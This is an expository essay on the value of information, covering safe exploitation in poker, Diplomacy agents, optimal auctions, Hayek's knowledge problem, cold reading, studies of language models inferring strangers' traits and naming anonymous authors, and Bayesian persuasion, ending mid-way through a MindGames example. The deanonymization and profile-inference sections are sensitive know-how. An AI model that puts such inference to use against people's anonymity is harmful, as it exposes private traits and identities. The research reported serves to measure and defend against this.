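A player who always chooses paper earns 0.25 per round from an opponent who favours rock, but loses 1 per round once the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Always playing paper is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent has switched is below 20%. The player can hedge by playing paper half the time and the equilibrium strategy the other half, which halves the gain to 0.125 and the greatest possible average loss to 0.5.

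In poker, a player can do better than this simple mixture. One method is to calculate a strategy assuming that the opponent follows the suspected pattern with probability *p* and otherwise plays as well as possible. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested this in Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker with a six-card deck. Against one opponent, setting *p* to one half captured 46% of the gain from a best response with only 6% of the best response's exploitability. Exploitability is the most that a perfectly informed opponent could win beyond the value of the game. This works because some ways of exploiting a weakness lose very little if the weakness doesn't exist.

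Li and Huang's own system adds two safeguards. It changes its play only when the opponent's actions differ from equilibrium by more than chance would explain. Before using a new strategy, it calculates the most that strategy could lose against any opponent, and rejects it if the loss would exceed a fixed limit. If the system misjudges an opponent, it may miss an opportunity, but it won't lose more than the limit on average.

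Li and Huang compared their system with others against 24 artificial opponents. A cautious method waited until it had enough evidence to exploit a weakness fully. In 800 hands, it never acted against any of the 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions. A bolder method immediately played a best response to its current guess and lost 0.66 chips per hand to one of these opponents. Li and Huang's system earned 6.2 times as much as the cautious one and always stayed within its budget. However, checking the worst case requires going through the entire game, which is possible in Leduc hold'em but not in full no-limit hold'em.

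A stricter kind of safe exploitation allows no expected loss. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define it as trying to exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game. A player can do this by risking only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors that adds the move feather, an equilibrium player gains 1 when the opponent plays feather, and can then risk that gain by playing paper for one round. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes, so strict safety rules out any exploitation. Jeary and Turrini add that the usual methods require a known equilibrium. Only approximations exist for no-limit hold'em, so they propose guaranteeing the worst-case result of the approximate strategy instead.

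### Where the guarantee ends

An approximate equilibrium strategy can beat top human players and still lose to an opponent trained specifically against it. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy, using only games against itself. DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. The researchers then trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of DORA, and it won 90.5% of the time. This program had unlimited access to DORA, so it could learn weaknesses that people had not found in their practice games.

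Brown and Sandholm note that AI systems beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but people learned to beat them with more experience. Niemeijer had only 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, so the match doesn't show how Ataraxos would do against an opponent who had studied it for years.

Even an exact equilibrium strategy loses its guarantee when there are three or more players. One player's mistake can hurt both that player and the equilibrium player while benefiting a third. The guarantee also fails when two sides' interests are not directly opposed, as with a seller and a buyer who both gain from a sale.

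Another difficulty is that a game may have several equilibria. If everyone drives on the left, nobody gains by switching to the right, and vice versa. A brilliant driver who knows all of physics but has never seen the country's roads still lacks one bit of information, which side to drive on, and a wrong guess could be fatal. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, because if the players choose strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium.

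Pluribus won at six-player poker without a guarantee that it would, perhaps because poker players have little need to cooperate. In the full version of Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that the game's design prevents any player from winning without help from others. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. If one player supports another's attack, the two orders have to match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they depend on shared habits to guess what their allies will do.

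Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA on the seven-player game without human data. They tested it by putting one agent among six copies of another. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The "human-start agent" began with human games and then improved by playing against itself.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score (± standard error) |
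|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4 |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% ± 1.0 |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% ± 0.7 |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% ± 2.4 |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% ± 0.7 |

DORA scored below average among the SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot did even worse among DORAs, so weak play alone doesn't explain DORA's score. The best evidence that conventions matter comes from DORA's two training runs. Both versions learned by the same method from the same rules, yet each did poorly among copies of the other. They had apparently settled on different conventions, and neither could infer the other's from the rules.

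A lone agent can do very well against six identical opponents if it shares their habits. The human-start agent scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot, more than twice its equal share. A large enough advantage in skill can apparently make up for unfamiliar habits, since DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program trained on more than 150,000 human games (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*). All of the opponents in these seven-player tests were programs, however, so the results are only indirect evidence of how DORA would do among people.

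What DORA lacked was population knowledge, in this case the usual habits of human players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a way to supply this knowledge without merely copying people. A network first learns to predict human moves. The agent then looks for strong moves but pays a penalty for departing from the predictions. In a simple version, it chooses move *a* with probability proportional to

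$$h(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where *h(a)* is the probability that a human would choose the move, *Q(a)* is how well the agent expects it to turn out, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If two plans are equally good and people choose the first 90% of the time, so does the agent. If one plan is much better, the agent can choose it even though few people would. Agents of this kind predicted human moves at least as well as agents that only imitated people, and played much better.

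Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages. It used human data for both negotiating and planning. Its language model learned from messages people had sent during online games. Its planning system penalized departures from human play, both in its predictions of other players and in its own moves.

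## Auctions: selling without knowing what buyers would pay

Economists can calculate exactly how much a seller loses by not knowing what buyers would pay, though the seller has no guarantee like the one that protects an equilibrium player in two-player poker.

Suppose a seller owns a painting that is worth nothing to them, and there is one possible buyer. The buyer's value, meaning the most they would pay, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (in thousands of dollars). If the seller knew this value, they could charge just under it and earn 1/2 on average. Without knowing it, they can only name a price *p*, which the buyer accepts with probability 1 − *p*. The seller then earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is at most 1/4, at a price of 1/2. Asking the buyer doesn't help, because a buyer whose answer sets the price will name a low figure.

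A little information about the particular buyer recovers part of the loss. If the seller learns one bit, whether the buyer's value is above or below 1/2, the best prices are 1/2 and 1/4 respectively, and average earnings rise from 0.25 to about 0.31. A second bit raises them to 0.39.

### The second-price auction

A seller with more than one buyer can use the competition between them to get them to reveal honestly what they would pay. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) proposed an auction in which buyers submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

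In this auction, buyers do best by bidding exactly what the object is worth to them. Suppose a buyer values the painting at $100. If the highest rival bid is $80, the buyer pays $80 whether they bid $81 or $500, and would forgo a $20 gain by bidding $70. If the highest rival bid is $120, the buyer can win only by overbidding, and would lose $20. The seller therefore learns every buyer's value, but only by promising in advance that the winner's price won't depend on the winner's own bid.

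In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where winners pay what they bid, buyers have to guess what their rivals will do. With two buyers whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half their value in equilibrium, and the right fraction changes with the number of rivals. In a second-price auction, buyers need no information about each other, which Vickrey considered a major advantage. The second-price format does require that buyers don't collude and that the seller can't slip in a fake bid just below the highest one.

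### The best possible auction

Now suppose there are two buyers with independent values, each between 0 and 1 as before. A fully informed seller would earn the higher value, which averages 2/3, while a second-price auction brings in the lower, which averages 1/3.

The seller can do better by setting a reserve price, a minimum below which they keep the painting. With a reserve price of 1/2, there are three possible outcomes:

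- Both values are above 1/2 (probability 1/4), and the winner pays the lower one, which averages 2/3.
- Only one value is above 1/2 (probability 1/2), and that buyer pays 1/2.
- Neither is above 1/2 (probability 1/4), and the seller earns nothing.

The average is 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, or about 0.417.

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved that no procedure can earn more. The proof has to cover every possible auction, with any number of rounds, fees and special rules. Myerson simplified this by showing that every auction has an equivalent in which buyers report their values and have no reason to lie. The seller could collect the reports and then play the original auction on each buyer's behalf, exactly as the buyer would have. The proof therefore only needs to consider auctions in which buyers report truthfully.

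In any of these, the seller's average revenue depends only on who gets the object in each situation, provided that a buyer with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing. Clever payment rules make no difference. On average, the seller earns the winner's

$$c(v) = v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}$$

where *v* is the winner's value, *F(v)* is the probability that a buyer's value is *v* or less, and *f(v)* is the probability density at *v*. The subtracted term is the discount that the seller must leave to buyers with higher values, who could otherwise pretend that their value was only *v*. In the example, *c(v)* is 2*v* − 1, which is negative below 1/2. The best the seller can do is to sell to the buyer with the higher *c(v)* and keep the painting if both are negative, which is what the second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2 does.

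A superintelligent seller with the same information would also earn 5/12. The remaining gap of 1/4 is the value of information for a seller who already uses the best design. Two-thirds of it goes to the buyers as discounts, and the other third is lost when the painting goes unsold.

To earn 5/12, the seller must also know how buyers' values are distributed, because the right reserve price depends on that distribution. Myerson warns that the method is "garbage-in, garbage-out". A seller who overestimated buyers' values and set a reserve price of 0.8 would earn only 0.29, less than with no reserve price at all.

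### One more buyer

A third buyer is worth more to the seller than the reserve price. With three buyers and no reserve price, the seller receives the second-highest value, which averages 1/2, while the best design with two buyers earns 5/12 on average.

| Buyers | Seller knows every value | Best auction without knowing | Second-price auction, no reserve price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
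| 2 | 0.667 | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.531 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, showed that this holds quite generally. Their argument is easiest to follow when the seller goes from one buyer to two. With one buyer, the best design earns the average of the larger of *c(v)* and zero. With two buyers and no reserve price, the auction earns the average of the larger of their two *c(v)*s. The second buyer's *c(v)* replaces the fixed zero and itself averages zero. Since only the larger number counts, this replacement can't lower the seller's average earnings and usually raises them.

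The result requires buyers to resemble each other and *c(v)* to rise with *v*. The extra buyer must also be serious, meaning they value the object at least as much as the seller does. In the simplest case, a newcomer with a 30% chance of being serious is worth 30% as much as one who is certain to be serious.

Bulow and Klemperer conclude that sellers will often do better to look for more buyers than to collect information and calculate the best auction design. They apply this to the 1993 sale of Paramount, which had agreed to sell itself to Viacom on terms that discouraged a rival bidder, QVC. Paramount argued that the deal had got it a higher price than an open auction would have. The Delaware courts sided with QVC, and Bulow and Klemperer agree with the courts' decision.

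### When buyers' values are clues to each other

Myerson's limit of 5/12 depends on the buyers' values being independent. If they are correlated, a seller can in theory take everything.

Myerson gives an example in which two buyers each value an object at either $10 or $100, and their values match two times out of three. The higher value averages $70. Suppose the seller always sells to the buyer who reports the higher value, charges the value reported, and settles ties by a coin flip. A buyer who values the object at $100 is then tempted to report $10. One time in three, the other buyer's value is $10, and the liar has a half chance of getting the object for $90 less than it is worth to them, so lying gains them $15 on average.

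To remove the temptation, the seller attaches a bet to every report of $10. The buyer pays $30 if the other buyer reports $100 and receives $15 if the other reports $10. An honest buyer breaks even on average, because the other buyer's value is $10 two times out of three. For a liar the odds are reversed, so the bet loses $15 on average, which exactly cancels the gain from lying. Neither buyer gains by lying, and the seller earns the full $70.

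Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out when suitable bets exist. In the standard version, a buyer's beliefs about the others must not be a weighted average of the beliefs that buyer would have if they valued the item differently. Almost any correlation satisfies this condition if there are enough possible outcomes to bet on. The theory therefore implies that private information is usually worthless to the people who have it. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, call this implication unrealistic.

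One reason it rarely works is the size of the bets. If the values in Myerson's example matched only 51% of the time, a buyer who wanted a $10 object would have to risk paying about $560. Many buyers would refuse such a bet, and others couldn't pay if they lost. Buyers can also collude. If both always report $10 in Myerson's auction, the seller gives away the object and pays them $20 as well. (Myerson notes that a different set of bets makes honesty the only equilibrium, though that doesn't stop buyers from making a secret deal.)

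The seller must also know what buyers with each value believe about the other buyers. Lopomo and colleagues found that a seller who is slightly unsure of these beliefs can still take the whole gain from the sale, but one who is unsure enough cannot. In some cases, that seller can do no better than offer everyone the same contract. The bets work without facts about the individual buyer, but they require unusually precise knowledge of the population, which few sellers have.

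### Hayek's knowledge problem

An auctioneer knows which fact is missing, but someone planning a whole economy would often not know what to ask. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, wrote that if a planner had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But no single mind ever has it all, because much of it is what Hayek called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. One person knows that a machine is idle, and another knows that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave out such details because they lump together things that differ in location and quality.

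Hayek proposed leaving decisions to the people on the spot, who could learn what they needed to know about the rest of the world from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and the people who use it use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

People may also have reasons to mislead a planner. Vickrey considered a public agency that buys a product from all its suppliers and resells it. To find the right price, the agency needs to know the suppliers' costs and the customers' demand, and both groups could gain by misreporting them. Vickrey devised payments that give each supplier and customer the best result when they report truthfully, but the agency would then pay suppliers more than it collected from customers. The public would have to cover the difference, and Vickrey doubted that the scheme would be worth the cost.

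### Does AI change this?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the strongest case that it does. They argue that AI can record knowledge that people could never put into words, for instance by learning from video or transcripts of experts at work. Once headquarters has this knowledge, the person on the spot loses their advantage. AI also lets headquarters process far more information at once.

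In their model, a company has *N* local branches, and headquarters can process information about *K* of them. Let *λ* be how many times more an investment is worth when headquarters coordinates the branches, and *α* the share of its uncoordinated value that a local manager could get without headquarters. If local knowledge is transferable and the branches are alike, central ownership is certainly better when

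$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 100 branches, *K* = 10 and *α* = 0.2, coordination would have to make investments about 12 times as valuable. If AI raised *K* to 100, a gain of just over 20% would be enough.

Some companies centralized decisions about their shops long before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. These are good examples of central planning inside a company, but they are weak evidence that a planner could do without markets, because both companies bought their supplies at market prices and had competitors. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, also doubts that a model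 of a company can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He adds that headquarters has unspoken knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains, and that AI could pass it to a local restaurant owner, who would then no longer need the franchise.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues the opposing case, partly on the basis of unspoken knowledge, such as a bank manager's sense that something is wrong with a borrower. This part of the argument is not very convincing, because the essay itself concedes that driving was once a standard example of a skill nobody could write down, and cars now drive themselves.

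The institute's better argument is that some facts don't exist until somebody acts. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched it anyway, and people discovered they wanted one. The institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, because the product helped create the demand for it. A very intelligent planner might have made the same guess as Morita, who had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, but it would still have had to sell some Walkmans to find out whether the guess was right.

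In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines sided with Hayek. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2026), the company wrote that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is unspoken, local, short-lived and privately held. DBx goes further, saying that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. This is an exaggeration, since Walmart restocks its shelves using software that an abacus could not replace.

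Greater processing power doesn't give buyers a reason to be honest, so Myerson's limit applies to an AI planner that relies on what people report. An AI system could get around the limit by inferring what people would pay from their past purchases, and each bit it learned would be worth something, as in the example with one buyer. But customers who know that today's purchases will set tomorrow's prices have a reason to buy less today, which makes their purchases a less reliable guide to what they would pay.

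## Cold readers and language models: guessing facts about a stranger

A stranger's past purchases, clothes, speech and writing all offer clues about them. We can easily overestimate how much someone has learned from such clues, because people can seem to know a stranger well without having learned anything about them.

Hyman (1977), in *Cold Reading*, explains how fortune-tellers persuade clients they have never met that they know all about the clients' personalities and problems. Hyman, a psychologist, read palms for money as a teenager.

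### How cold reading works

The simplest method requires no facts about the client. The reader memorizes a speech made of statements that are true of nearly everyone, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," so the same speech works on almost any client.

A more skilled reader adds likely guesses based on the client's age, clothes and way of speaking. Hyman recommends studying opinion polls, because someone's age, education and home region help predict how they vote. He also retells a magician's story from the 1930s about a young woman who visited a character reader. She wore expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress and shoes for people with foot trouble. The reader concluded that her husband had recently died and left her with no money, so she now had a job that kept her on her feet. Most of the reader's female clients came about love or money, so the reader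 also guessed, correctly, that she wanted to remarry and felt guilty about doing it so soon.

Clients also supply many of the facts themselves. The reader says something general and watches how the client reacts, or phrases a guess as a question and later repeats the answer as an insight. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client did 75% of the talking and afterwards insisted that she hadn't said a word. A chatbot can also question the person it is talking to.

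Stories like these are weak evidence of how well the guessing works, because people rarely retell the readings that failed. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, writers on the subject tend to overestimate what the basic techniques can achieve. The Society for Psychical Research, which owns the encyclopedia, investigates claims of psychic powers and so has some stake in the question, but the criticism seems fair. The evidence for the memorized speech is much better.

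### One sketch for 39 students

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave a personality test to 39 psychology students. A week later, each student received a typed sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of which came from an astrology book sold at newsstands.

The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it a 5, 18 a 4 and five a lower score, for a mean of 4.26. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had found something similar in their sketch. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

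Since every student got the same sketch, it contained no information about which student was reading it. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, so learning that this is true of someone yields only about 0.04 bits of information. A cold reader can make a more informative statement, but only at a greater risk of being wrong. For example, only 12 students agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic.

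Psychologists call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed the later studies, most of which also used university students. People accept a general sketch more readily if it is flattering and if they believe someone wrote it just for them. The status of whoever delivers it matters mainly when the sketch is unflattering. It makes no clear difference whether the sketch is handwritten or printed by a computer.

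Dickson and Kelly reject gullibility as the reason people accept these sketches. Many of the statements fit, and people have nothing to compare them with. When researchers asked separately about accuracy and uniqueness, students recognized that an accurate sketch could describe their classmates equally well, though they often don't seem to consider this unless asked.

Real knowledge of a person may not make a sketch of them more convincing. In a 1955 experiment that Hyman describes, two experienced psychologists wrote sketches of 44 students from the results of a standard personality test. Each student then chose between their own sketch and a fake one, and 26 chose the fake. The students weren't good at recognizing the real sketches, but the result is within the range of chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer fakes.

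Readers can fool themselves too. Hyman came to believe in palmistry because his clients were satisfied. At a friend's suggestion, he then told some of them the opposite of what their palms indicated, and these readings were just as successful. A client's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a reader knows anything. A better test is to compare the reader's guesses with facts the reader couldn't see.

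### What one clue can do

Staab, Vero and colleagues tested language models this way in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). In one of their examples, someone complains online about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions have to turn right from the left-hand lane.

Suppose 1% of the writers on a forum live in Melbourne, and a remark like this is 500 times likelier from a resident than from anyone else. The odds that the writer lives there start at 1 to 99, and the remark multiplies them by 500:

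$$\frac{1}{99} \times 500 \approx 5.05$$

Odds of 5.05 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 83%, so the guess is good but will be wrong about one time in six.

The remark is target-specific information, but it only helps a reader who has the right population knowledge. A reader who has never heard of hook turns will leave the probability at 1%. If the writer had complained only about heavy traffic, which people do everywhere, any reader, however intelligent, would leave it at 1%.

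Reasoning matters more when the clues are weak and scattered. Five independent remarks, each three times as likely to come from a resident as from a non-resident, raise the probability that the speaker is a resident from 1% to 71%. But the reader has to notice all five and give each the right weight.

### Traits from ordinary comments

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. They read the comments and labelled eight traits wherever they could: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the harder cases, while the models saw only the comments.

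GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses did 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%), and got 86% of locations right. Some labels depended on the name of a forum, such as one about Houston, but GPT-4 worked out many of these from the text alone. The researchers estimated that it cost 1/100 as much as using people and took 1/240 of the time.

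These figures measure agreement with people, who may have been wrong. They also cover only the cases in which people found a clue. With eight traits and 520 profiles, there were 4,160 possible labels, and the researchers were at least "quite certain" of 1,066. For the other three-quarters, the comments may have contained too little information for anyone to infer the trait. GPT-4 did very well at interpreting clues, but the result doesn't mean it could describe 85% of a random stranger's traits.

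People who post a lot leave many more clues. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, used GPT-4 to profile 250 Reddit users with an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced about 86 facts per user, including health conditions and relationships. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 and accepted all those that the system had marked as fairly or very certain, which was 98% of them. The users were pseudonymous, so the checkers could judge whether the posts supported a claim but not whether it was true. (Whether such a profile would make someone easier to persuade is a separate question.)

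In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), Google's Gemini identified the occupations of social media users with 78% accuracy at the broader of two levels of detail and 62% at the finer one. A 2015 method scored 22% and 13%.

A single post usually reveals much less. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 posts, averaging 92 characters, from 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey, so the researchers didn't have to rely on labellers' guesses. A Claude model guessed the writer's race correctly 79% of the time, but always answering "white" would have scored the same, because 79% of the writers were white. The model recognized only 17% of the Black writers.

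Claude did somewhat better than a strategy of always naming the most common group when guessing sex (69% against 54%) and ideology (35% against 31%), but no better on the other six traits. The other two models in the test declined to guess for most posts. A stronger model might find a little more in the same posts, but many of them probably contain no clue to the author's education or income. Without a clue, the best strategy is to name the most common group, as in the game where the best guess is always 7.

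### Naming the author

Picking out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits of information, and a few ordinary facts can provide many of them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents with web access could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, but the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers for the test. The agents named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly. The researchers acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. In a more realistic test, the agents appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from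 partly redacted interviews, though the researchers couldn't confirm every match.

By November, a model could often name a text's author without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates.

| Kind of text | Author named correctly |
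|---|---|
| 15 stories by very popular authors | 100% |
| Peer reviews published by *Nature* journals | 78% |
| Comments by very active Reddit users | 69% |
| Reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference | 55% |
| Scientific papers (at least one author) | 46% |

The most striking case is the 15,000 conference reviews, because neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. The other texts appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. Fable 5.2's confidence was also somewhat informative. When the model gave a confidence of 25% or more, it named the correct author 87% of the time.

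### Recall or inference

One objection is that these systems may be remembering the answers instead of working them out. Staab and colleagues used comments from 2012 to 2016, which could well have been in GPT-4's training data. They tested whether models could reproduce the comments and found that the models had memorized almost nothing except a few common web addresses and quotations. But a model can remember a fact about someone without remembering the exact words, so the test doesn't fully answer the objection.

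Lermen and colleagues also argue that memory alone can't explain the results, because their systems did much better with more reasoning effort. Desai and colleagues weaken this argument by pointing out that thinking for longer also helps models recall rare facts. In their own tests, more effort raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 8% to 38% on Reddit users it rated a little familiar, but only from 88% to 89% on those it rated very familiar.

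Fable 5.2 can't have remembered the conference reviews, because they were never public, but it had probably read other things by the same people. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, correctly attributed 92% of the stories by writers it said it knew well, but none of the 91 stories by writers unknown to it. Naming an author therefore seems to require both memory and inference. The model has to recognize that a new text resembles older ones, which it can't do if it has read nothing by the author. The people it can name are not really strangers, because its training included information specifically about them.

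A model can infer a writer's traits without having read anything else by them. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested this with three handwritten exam answers about happiness, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The models had to match the answers to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. Random guessing gets a third of the matches right on average. Claude Fable 5 got 94% and DeepSeek V4 got 23%.

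Lee used texts that go against the usual pattern. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old wrote about season tickets for ice hockey. The weaker models usually attributed the formal answer to one of the adults. DeepSeek V4 reported an average confidence of 88%, like a bad cold reader who never shows doubt.

When Lee truthfully told Fable 5, the best model, that the answers came from a community-college biology exam, its accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Relevant facts improve a good reasoner's guesses on average, but they can mislead in a particular case.

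The 94% comes from repeated trials on the same three texts, so it doesn't show how often Fable 5 can judge age from writing. The list of possible writers also helped a great deal. Without it, Fable 5 estimated the 17-year-old's age correctly in only 26% of trials, and the best model did so in 33%. Still, Fable 5's success on the matching task is hard to explain as recall.

### Which defences help

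Removing obvious identifiers from a text reduces what a model can infer about its writer, but less than one might expect. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial tool that deleted the names of places, people and organizations, as well as dates, ages and other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the traits they tested, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% when the writer had more or less stated the answer, but only from 78% to 64% when finding it took more reasoning.

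According to Desai and colleagues, having an AI model rewrite a text only partially protects its author from being identified. A rewrite can disguise the writer's style while preserving what they said. Someone who paraphrases the complaint about the intersection but keeps "hook turn" still reveals that the city is Melbourne. Replacing "hook turn" with "traffic light" would remove the clue, but the writer would first have to recognize it as a clue.

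Writers can't rely on models to refuse, either. In 2023, Google's models declined 10.7% of requests to infer personal traits, and other companies' models declined fewer than 3%. Desai and colleagues found that 2026 models still rarely refuse to name an author. Deleting old posts may keep them out of future training data, but it doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk downloads of users' posts to make it harder to identify people on a large scale, but they did not test how much this would help.

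## MindGames: persuading someone whose beliefs and values are hidden

A persuader who can't work out what a stranger believes and wants can still ask, or look for a message that works on everyone. Economists have calculated how much a persuader who can't ask loses by not knowing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both start from a 30% probability of guilt, and the judge convicts if the evidence raises it to at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question but must report the results honestly, and the judge knows all this.

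An investigation that always reveals the truth gets a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can double that with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 has an even chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

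The judge makes no mistake in reasoning. Averaged over all 100 cases, the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt is still 30% (60 cases at 50% and 40 at zero). Honest evidence can't raise that average, but the prosecutor can put as many cases as possible exactly at the threshold.

To do this, the prosecutor needs to know this particular judge's threshold. If the judge requires 70%, the same investigation gets no convictions. A prosecutor who knew the higher threshold would let the investigation point to only about 13 innocent people, and would get 43 convictions.

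| Investigation | Convictions if the judge requires 50% | Convictions if the judge requires 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Always reveals the truth | 30% | 30% |
| Best for a 70% threshold | 43% | 43% |
| Best for a 50% threshold | 60% | 0% |

If the two thresholds are equally likely, the prosecutor should plan for the stricter judge and get 43%, since planning for the lenient one gets 30% on average. Knowing the threshold would raise the average to 51%, so the value of information is about 9 percentage points. Planning for the lenient judge is worthwhile only if the prosecutor is at least 71% sure that the judge is lenient.

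Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2025), in *Persuasion without Priors*, point out that a persuader who even slightly overestimates the listener's willingness can fail to persuade anyone. They look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, measured against what a persuader who knew the listener would achieve. By their formula, a prosecutor who knows only that the threshold is between 50% and 70% should use the cautious investigation about two-thirds of the time and a bolder one otherwise. This limits the average loss to 14 percentage points. If the prosecutor has no idea of the threshold, the loss can reach 1/*e*, or about 37 points.

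*Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) models a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's prior and plans for the worst one. Guilt comes in degrees in the model. A prosecutor who shared the judge's prior, and knew it, would aim for a conviction in every case above a certain degree of guilt and give up on the rest. The ignorant prosecutor hedges by aiming for convictions in more kinds of cases, with a lower probability of conviction in each. Greater ignorance always hurts the prosecutor, but it doesn't always help the judge, because hedging can lead to convictions of completely innocent people.

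*Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) proposes a rule that also uses the persuader's best guess. The persuader first keeps only the policies with the best worst-case result, then uses the guess to choose among them. If the judge might demand certainty, a prosecutor following this rule discloses everything.

### Three proposals and nine facts

In most conversations, a persuader can ask what the other person believes and values. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test whether people and language models do so. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others believe and want, and the "planning" kind uses that understanding to change what someone will do.

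The persuader has to get a target to choose one of three proposals. In one scenario, each proposal may raise, lower or not affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the target is missing four. The target gives a proposal one point for each effect it likes and subtracts one for each effect it dislikes. Effects it doesn't know about don't change the score.

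Suppose that the persuader wants proposal A, and that the target likes safety, speed and trust. The target doesn't know that A increases speed, that B increases both speed and trust, or that C reduces safety. Its scores might then change like this:

| Proposal | Score at the start | After learning about A and C | After learning all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
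| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

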